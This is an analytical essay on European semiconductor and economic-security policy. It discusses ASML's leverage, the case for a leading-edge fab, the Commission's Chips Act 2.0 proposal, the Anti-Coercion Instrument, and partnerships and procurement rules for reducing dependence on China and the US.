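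The dispute over cheap car chips also casts doubt on the idea that being indispensable protects Europe from economic pressure. China retaliated against the Netherlands even though the country is home to ASML, Europe's best chokepoint. Stopping ASML's remaining sales to China would have cost the company a large part of its revenue, so the threat was out of proportion to the dispute. To deter this kind of pressure, Europe would need smaller threats that it was willing to carry out.

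### Does AI demand change the answer?

Poitiers has always based his case against leading-edge fabs on European industry's low demand for leading-edge chips. Poitiers and Schenk accept that AI has changed the market and that the surge in demand is unlikely to be cyclical. They still think a European leading-edge fab is unrealistic in the near future.

European demand for AI chips does not necessarily create demand for a European foundry. If a data centre in France buys 10,000 AI chips from Nvidia, Nvidia decides who makes them, and a fab in Germany benefits only if Nvidia places an order there. A European foundry would therefore need orders from American design firms or from European design firms much larger than today's. Companies and other groups consulted by the European Commission named weak demand from cloud and AI companies in Europe as an obstacle to making AI chips there. ASML's sales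 show how little chipmaking Europe has now, with only about 1% in Europe and about 80% in Asia, according to the Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*.

AI does undermine another of the 2021 judgements, that Europe was not at risk of a shortage of finished electronics. The Financial Times reports that demand from AI data centres is growing faster than manufacturers can expand production. In the last shortage, foundries served their biggest customers first. European buyers of AI hardware are small compared with the American cloud companies, so they could be served last.

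A fab would be an expensive, slow way to insure against this. One leading-edge plant costs more than all the state aid approved so far, and the Commission does not expect even pilot production before 2030. AI has made Europe's dependence more serious, but it has not solved the problem that stopped Magdeburg. The case for a fab would be much stronger if Nvidia or a large European designer committed to buying its output before construction began.

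### Can Europe use ASML without losing its customers?

Poitiers and Schenk do not discuss a conflict between two of the benefits they expect from indispensability. Europe can deter others only if they believe it might cut off their supplies, but a customer who believes that has a reason to look for another supplier.

China's behaviour suggests that the trade-off is real but limited. US restrictions encouraged Beijing to invest in replacements, as Poitiers and Weil noted in 2021. Yet European makers of mature chips are losing Chinese customers even though they have made no threats. Ebrahimi cites Chinese carmakers' plans to build cars using only domestic chips. China seems to replace foreign suppliers wherever it can, and ASML has kept its position mainly because its machines are hard to copy.

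If so, a technical lead protects a chokepoint better than restraint in using it does. Europe could occasionally restrict ASML's exports as leverage, provided that a substitute would take much longer to develop than the dispute would last. That is more likely to be true of EUV machines than of the older DUV ones. To keep its lead, ASML also has to keep spending on research, which it pays for with revenue from the exports that a government would be restricting.

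Dependence is also mutual. The Egmont Institute's *From Excellence to Scale* describes Belgium as indispensable in some areas of the industry but highly dependent on foreign suppliers and buyers. ASML is in the same position, since it needs American technology and Asian customers. If Europe stopped ASML's deliveries to TSMC, it would damage the main source of its own advanced chips. Threatening this is believable as a response to something drastic, such as an American ban on AI chips for Europe, but much less so in an ordinary trade dispute.

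### The Commission's new proposal

Three weeks after Poitiers and Schenk published their advice, the European Commission presented its *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The Commission has adopted some of their vocabulary, but the substance of the proposal follows their advice only in part. The proposal calls the EU an "indispensable player" and includes "indispensability" among the criteria for selecting strategic projects.

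| Poitiers and Schenk's advice | The Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| Map the chokepoints to defend or develop and the dependencies to reduce | A mapping of Europe's strengths, weaknesses and dependencies |
| Move beyond simple targets | Keeps the 2030 target |
| Do not try to copy the whole supply chain | First-of-a-kind aid for the whole chain, including equipment, materials and packaging |
| Accept that leading-edge production is unrealistic for now | Top priority for a leading-edge foundry, with pilot production possible in 2030–2033 |
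| Be cautious about steering demand to European chips | Public buyers may ask where chips come from and favour secure suppliers |

The foundry is the clearest point of disagreement, but it is one of several ambitious projects. *EU doesn't give up on leading-edge manufacturing ambitions* (van Gerven, 2026) lists a fab below 2nm, European AI processors, memory manufacturing and advanced chip design. Poitiers and Schenk warned against scattering public money in this way. The Commission rejected a more modest option of improving general conditions for the industry and relying on attracting foreign manufacturers.

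The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks its impact assessments, gave a negative opinion in January 2026 and asked how much sovereignty the Commission wanted for each type of chip. The board approved a revised version in March but still found too little analysis of the risk of misallocating resources. The strategic projects also have no budget yet, and the Commission can request one only for 2028–2034. For now, the new act, like the old one, has less money than its goals require.

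The rules for public buyers would probably do less than either side expects. Companies from countries with EU procurement agreements would count as domestic, which presumably includes American, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms. The preference would then mainly disadvantage Chinese suppliers and do little to reduce dependence on the United States. Governments also buy few chips, about 1% of the world total in 2022 according to Poitiers and Weil. Faster permits look more useful. The European Commission estimates that slower permitting and design add about €625 million to the cost of a €20 billion fab, and it proposes limiting the permitting process to 12 months.

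Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, welcomed most of the package, including its attention to demand, but objected to the Commission steering projects that companies should propose themselves (Sterling, 2026, *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'*). He was also sceptical of "buy European" rules, telling the Financial Times that "you have got to have something to buy from". He wants Europe's share of the world chip industry to move closer to its 18% share of world GDP, which is near the target that Poitiers and Schenk consider unattainable.

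Fouquet has an interest in more fabs and fewer rules, but he is probably right that companies know better than officials which projects can succeed commercially. That does not settle which projects deserve public money, because a company has little reason to consider whether its technology gives Europe bargaining power, or whether a sale abroad weakens that power. Poitiers and Schenk want officials to make that judgement, but acknowledge that few officials in Europe work on semiconductors full time.

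## Coercion by China and the US, and which partners to work with

How much bargaining power Europe needs depends on who might put pressure on it. In 2022 Poitiers and Weil saw little threat to the EU from chip sanctions, but by December 2025 García Bercero and Poitiers were advising it to prepare for coercion by the United States as well as China.

The 2022 view fitted the politics of the time, as the Biden administration had suspended Donald Trump's 2018 tariffs on European steel and aluminium. When the European Commission published its economic security strategy in June 2023, it could still count on American cooperation against Chinese pressure. In 2024 McCaffrey and Poitiers wrote mainly about China, but warned that disputes with the US could return after that year's presidential election.

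In 2025 Trump again imposed tariffs on European goods. In September, two months after agreeing a trade deal with the EU, he threatened more tariffs because the EU had fined Google €2.95 billion. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with an extra 10% tariff during a dispute over Greenland, then withdrew the threat, according to *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* by GMF, a transatlantic think tank. In November the US government proposed new tariffs on the EU and 13 other trading partners, as EUalive reported in *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* (2026).

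None of these threats involved chips, but the EU could already no longer assume that US chip restrictions would spare it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration, which was friendlier to the EU than Trump's, issued a rule that would have limited sales of AI chips to most countries, including 17 EU members. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

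### What another government could exploit

In its 2023 strategy, the Commission called for risk assessments of supply chains, critical infrastructure, technology security and economic coercion, but it never clearly defined economic security. McCaffrey and Poitiers wanted a narrow definition covering only trade shocks, especially deliberate ones. They reasoned that economists can compare the cost of protection with the cost of a disruption, but cannot judge what a country needs for its defence.

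García Bercero and Poitiers sort the threats by the weakness another government could exploit. One weakness is dependence on imports such as processed raw materials, batteries and some medicines, mainly from China. They also include American liquefied gas and weapons in this category, which Europeans had not previously counted as a risk.

Exports are a weakness too, because a large country can close its market. When the EU was deciding on tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024, China threatened to restrict imports of Spanish pork and French cognac, which matter a lot to some voters despite being a small part of the European economy. The EU imposed the tariffs anyway. Such tariffs can take effect unless a qualified majority of governments objects, meaning at least 15 of the 27 that represent at least 65% of the EU's population. García Bercero and Poitiers think the same threats might succeed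 against a decision that needs a qualified majority in favour.

They think the case for industrial policy is strongest for technologies that could reshape the world economy. A country that leads in one of these is hard to exclude from its supply chain, just as Europe is hard to exclude from the chip supply chain because of ASML. The last weakness is Europe's reliance on American finance and digital services, including cloud computing and satellites. During Trump's first term the US government pressed the payments network Swift to disconnect Iranian banks, yet the Commission left finance out of its 2023 strategy.

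In 2024 McCaffrey and Poitiers criticised the European debate for concentrating on imports, because China had more often blocked other countries' exports. Australia's wine industry, for example, lost a market that had bought 38% of its exports. But in October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on its rare-earth exports and stopped shipments of Nexperia's chips. The import risk now looks at least as serious as the export risk.

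### Why dependence is hard to measure

McCaffrey and Poitiers measured dependence with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If one country supplies 75% of a product and another 25%, the index is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. They treated anything above 0.6 as monopolistic. By that standard the EU had 972 monopolistic import products in 2019, up from 487 in 2001, and China was the main supplier of almost half of them.

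A product can have a high score without posing a problem for Europe. Artificial flowers and camping flasks come from highly concentrated markets, but losing them would do little harm. New suppliers can also appear quickly. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies of neon, krypton and xenon, prices rose sharply but soon fell as other producers entered the market.

Pisani-Ferry, Weder di Mauro and Zettelmeyer (2024), in *How to de-risk*, describe how the economists Isabelle Mejean and Pierre Rousseaux tried to filter out such cases. They started with 378 products on which the EU appeared to depend. For 105 of them, companies tend to stay with the same supplier for longer than the median, and 49 were in the top quarter on this measure. Of these, 21 were inputs that many other supply chains use, and China was the main supplier of 12. But this method can miss computer chips, and most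 critical raw materials fail at least one of its tests. Pisani-Ferry and colleagues conclude that governments should concentrate on a few categories where an interruption would obviously be very costly. García Bercero and Poitiers take the same approach and include semiconductors. That is sensible, but it makes chips a priority because experts judge them to be critical, and any industry with good lobbyists could make the same argument for itself.

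### A test before spending money

To guard against this, García Bercero and Poitiers propose four steps before the EU uses industrial policy for security:

1. Identify the dependencies and technologies that carry the greatest economic risk.
2. Assess whether the EU can realistically produce more, or keep or gain a technical lead.
3. Choose the most effective policy tools.
4. Develop partnerships to diversify foreign supply, which they call the most cost-effective way to reduce vulnerability.

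They do not work through an example, but chips make a good one. Mature chips easily pass the first step, since a shortage of them stopped European car plants in 2021. They also pass the second, because European companies already make them. At the third step, the Nexperia dispute suggests that subsidising another fab would not be enough, because the missing stage was packaging. The EU could instead subsidise packaging or require carmakers to have a second source. At the fourth step, it would compare the cost of these measures with the cost of using packaging plants in Malaysia or Vietnam, which would probably be cheaper.

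Leading-edge chips also pass the first step but, if Poitiers is right about European demand, fail the second for now. The best tools would then be research funding and support for equipment makers. The fourth step is awkward because the possible partners are Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and the authors consider the United States a possible coercer.

The test sets no thresholds, so the Commission could claim that almost any project passes. Under the test, officials also consider foreign suppliers last, when they may already have settled on a subsidy. If partnerships are usually the cheapest option, officials should compare them with European production before choosing a tool.

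### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

Diversifying supply takes years, so the EU needs a way to deter threats in the meantime. It adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) in 2023 for this purpose. The Commission first examines whether another government is using or threatening trade or investment restrictions to change a decision by the EU or a member state. The Council, where national governments vote, then decides by qualified majority whether this amounts to coercion. If talks with the other government fail, the Commission can retaliate in proportion to the harm. It can use almost any economic measure, including tariffs, export restrictions and exclusion from public contracts.

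China's treatment of Lithuania was the immediate reason for creating the ACI. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius under its own name. Other countries usually insist on the name of its capital, Taipei. China disrupted Lithuanian freight and later banned some Lithuanian products. Lithuania's exports to China fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2022, but China had bought only 1% of Lithuania's exports, so the economy as a whole hardly suffered. An OECD paper, *Lithuania’s trade dependencies*, also attributes the limited damage to low dependence on China and diverse exports.

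China also threatened to reject goods from other EU countries if they contained Lithuanian parts. This gave German manufacturers a reason to press Lithuania to back down and made a bilateral dispute a problem for the whole single market.

The EU complained to the World Trade Organization and allowed Lithuania to use its own money to help its companies. The US promised Lithuania $600 million in export credit, and Taiwan set up two funds for central and eastern Europe worth about €1.2 billion in total. McCaffrey and Poitiers thought the EU's response had failed to show unity or deter further coercion. They proposed a common fund to help companies find new customers and suppliers, so that the targeted country would not bear the cost alone.

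They recognised that a fund might encourage companies to take more risks in China and governments to provoke disputes at their neighbours' expense, so they suggested capped loans with strict conditions. Lithuania's experience suggests that such a fund would be cheap but might not do much. Only three companies used its loan scheme, borrowing €4.22 million of the €130 million available.

The Commission has since taken up the general idea. It planned to present a solidarity mechanism for countries facing coercion in December 2026, according to Lukas Schaupp's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a Global Trade Policy Observatory paper published that November.

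### Why the EU has not used it

The EU had still not used the ACI in November 2026, when Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) wrote in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the real question was whether member states could agree to deploy it. García Bercero and Poitiers think that China's response to the electric-car tariffs and Trump's 2025 tariffs could both have qualified. They argue that the instrument has lost credibility because the EU has not used it, and that it should not be only a last resort. Since the response has to be proportionate, the EU could answer a modest threat with a modest measure.

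They want governments to prepare first by discussing how to respond to likely threats, such as American retaliation against EU digital rules or Chinese limits on raw materials. The Commission should also map reverse dependencies, the goods that other countries need from Europe. A tariff may achieve little if the other country can sell elsewhere or absorb the cost. Withholding something it cannot buy elsewhere has a more direct effect, but the EU would have to be ready for escalation.

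The voting rule may be a bigger obstacle than poor preparation. The Global Trade Policy Observatory has recorded 27 episodes of coercion against EU countries since 2016. The broadest directly affected only seven members, and 12 countries do not appear in the data. A vote to recognise coercion therefore always needs support from governments that have little immediate stake in the dispute and may fear retaliation. This helps explain why the Commission has never put the question to them, although the figures don't show how they would have voted.

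Schaupp proposes that the Commission should decide whether coercion has taken place, while governments keep control over retaliation. This would allow the EU to name coercion before a majority of governments was ready to retaliate. But governments could still block retaliation, and an official finding without it might make the EU look weaker than saying nothing.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary bargaining works. In October 2026 China agreed to limit its exports of hybrid cars to Europe and to make its licences for rare-earth exports more predictable. Zurstrassen and Schaupp attribute the agreement to dialogue backed by credible leverage, but note that it did not address China's growing trade surplus or its overcapacity in chemicals and machinery.

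In 2024 McCaffrey and Poitiers cited the Commission's view that the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is meant to deter, so it would be a success if the EU never had to use it. After repeated threats from both China and the US, this no longer convincingly explains why the EU hasn't used it.

### From the G7 to the Pacific

Poitiers also changed his choice of partners because his view of the US had changed. In 2022 he and Weil wanted the EU to coordinate its chip subsidies with the US and other friendly governments instead of competing with them, because they thought this would achieve more for the same money. The EU and the US could already discuss such coordination in their Trade and Technology Council, and the US had approached Taiwan, South Korea and Japan about a chip alliance. Even then, Poitiers and Weil thought the planned cooperation was more about containing China than managing supply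 chains.

By December 2025, García Bercero and Poitiers doubted that the G7 could be useful against coercion when one of its members might be the coercer. They still saw room to cooperate with the US on particular problems such as critical raw materials. For broader coordination, they proposed an informal group with the UK, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea. They also recommended a supply-chain agreement with the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) countries, which include Japan, Canada, Malaysia and Vietnam.

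This plan would help with some parts of the chip supply chain. Japan makes the light-sensitive coatings that fabs need, South Korea makes memory chips, and Southeast Asia has packaging plants. But Taiwan belongs to neither group, so the plan would do little to reduce Europe's dependence on TSMC. It would also leave the EU to deal separately with the US, which leads in chip design.

Parts of it are under way. The EU and the CPTPP countries launched an early-warning network for supply chains in Hanoi on 26 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Asia-Pacific pact launch network to detect supply chain risks early* (2026). The network is voluntary and non-binding, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *EU seeks closer trade ties with Trans-Pacific bloc*, so no member has to share scarce supplies in a crisis. Canada and the EU have announced an alliance that includes an "economic security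 space", according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026). The EU has also signed a trade deal with Indonesia, as EUbusiness reports in *EU and Indonesia sign comprehensive trade and investment deal* (2026). Indonesia is one of the markets García Bercero and Poitiers had singled out.

Such trade deals should help exporters more than importers. García Bercero and Poitiers point out that EU tariffs are already low or zero on many goods for which Europe depends on China, so a new agreement gives buyers little reason to switch suppliers. They prefer to combine trade rules with investment finance and technical help, as in the partnership the EU signed with South Africa in November 2025.

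### Would "Buy Europe" rules help?

If companies do not change suppliers in response to trade agreements, governments can favour certain suppliers directly. On 3 December 2025, the day after García Bercero and Poitiers published their brief, the Commission presented its new economic security doctrine. The Commission planned to introduce European preference criteria in strategic sectors, according to Bruegel's *What can Europe do to mitigate economic security risks?* (2025). Joris Teer, an analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies, argues for local-content rules that would include the G7 and other partners.

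The case for preference rules is that new factories need customers. Companies often save money by buying from Chinese suppliers, while the rest of the economy bears much of the risk. A subsidy can fund a plant without guaranteeing it customers, as Intel's experience in Magdeburg suggests. A content rule creates some of the missing demand, and sharing the rule among allies creates a larger market than Europe could offer alone.

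García Bercero and Poitiers argue that "Buy Europe" rules would break the EU's international commitments and drive away the partners it needs. They also consider the rules unnecessary for reducing dependence on China, because China has not joined the WTO agreement on government procurement and the EU can therefore already exclude Chinese bidders from many contracts. They prefer resilience criteria like those in the EU's Net Zero Industry Act, which require public buyers to diversify when one country supplies more than half of the EU's imports of a product.

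Suppose China supplied 80% of Europe's imports of a mature chip. A resilience rule would favour Japanese and German suppliers equally over Chinese ones, while a strict European preference would favour only the German suppliers. The strict rule might create more production in Europe, but it would raise costs for buyers and give Japan less reason to cooperate. That looks like a poor trade-off, since European fabs need Japanese materials. Teer's approach avoids much of this problem by counting partners' production, but it requires the partners to agree on common rules and assumes that the US would be a reliable member.

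The Commission's proposed rules for public buyers of chips come close to this approach, because they would treat suppliers from many partner countries as domestic. There is little evidence yet on how such rules affect supply or partners' behaviour.

A planned "diversification instrument" could matter more, because it would also affect private companies. *EU trade chief wants a new tool to break Europe's dependence* (Stan, 2026) reports that Maroš Šefčovič wants it to push industry away from relying on single suppliers in sensitive sectors. Zurstrassen and Schaupp suggest basing it on import concentration and security risk, without naming any country. That would be a broader version of the resilience criteria that García Bercero and Poitiers support.

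### Who should coordinate, and what the Commission took up

Economic security involves trade, industry and foreign policy, so García Bercero and Poitiers want more coordination without transferring many powers to Brussels. A group of commissioners would set priorities, and national governments would discuss risks and responses in a new Council working group. Ministers would meet to discuss economic security at least once a year. Enrico Letta, the former Italian prime minister, proposed an Economic Security Council in 2024. Schaupp's reform would give the Commission the power to decide.

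A working group is easier to create, but it cannot make a reluctant government act. Kristeri (2026), in *The EU's geoeconomic gap*, also favours modest steps, such as sharing more information among member states and clarifying when the EU can use its existing instruments. These steps would at least give governments fewer excuses to delay.

The Commission's response to the December 2025 brief has been mixed:

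| García Bercero and Poitiers's recommendation | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Reduce digital and financial dependence | Acknowledged the problem in its doctrine but announced no policies for it |
| Map reverse dependencies and prepare the ACI | Said little about either in the doctrine |
| Avoid "Buy Europe" rules | Planned European preference criteria |
| Create a Council working group | Proposed other improvements to coordination, but not this |
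| Agree on supply chains with the CPTPP | Did not make it a priority in the doctrine, but launched the voluntary network a year later |

The Commission has come closest to following their advice on the CPTPP, where cooperation has so far required little of governments. It has done much less to prepare for retaliation, which would require governments to accept losses for one another.
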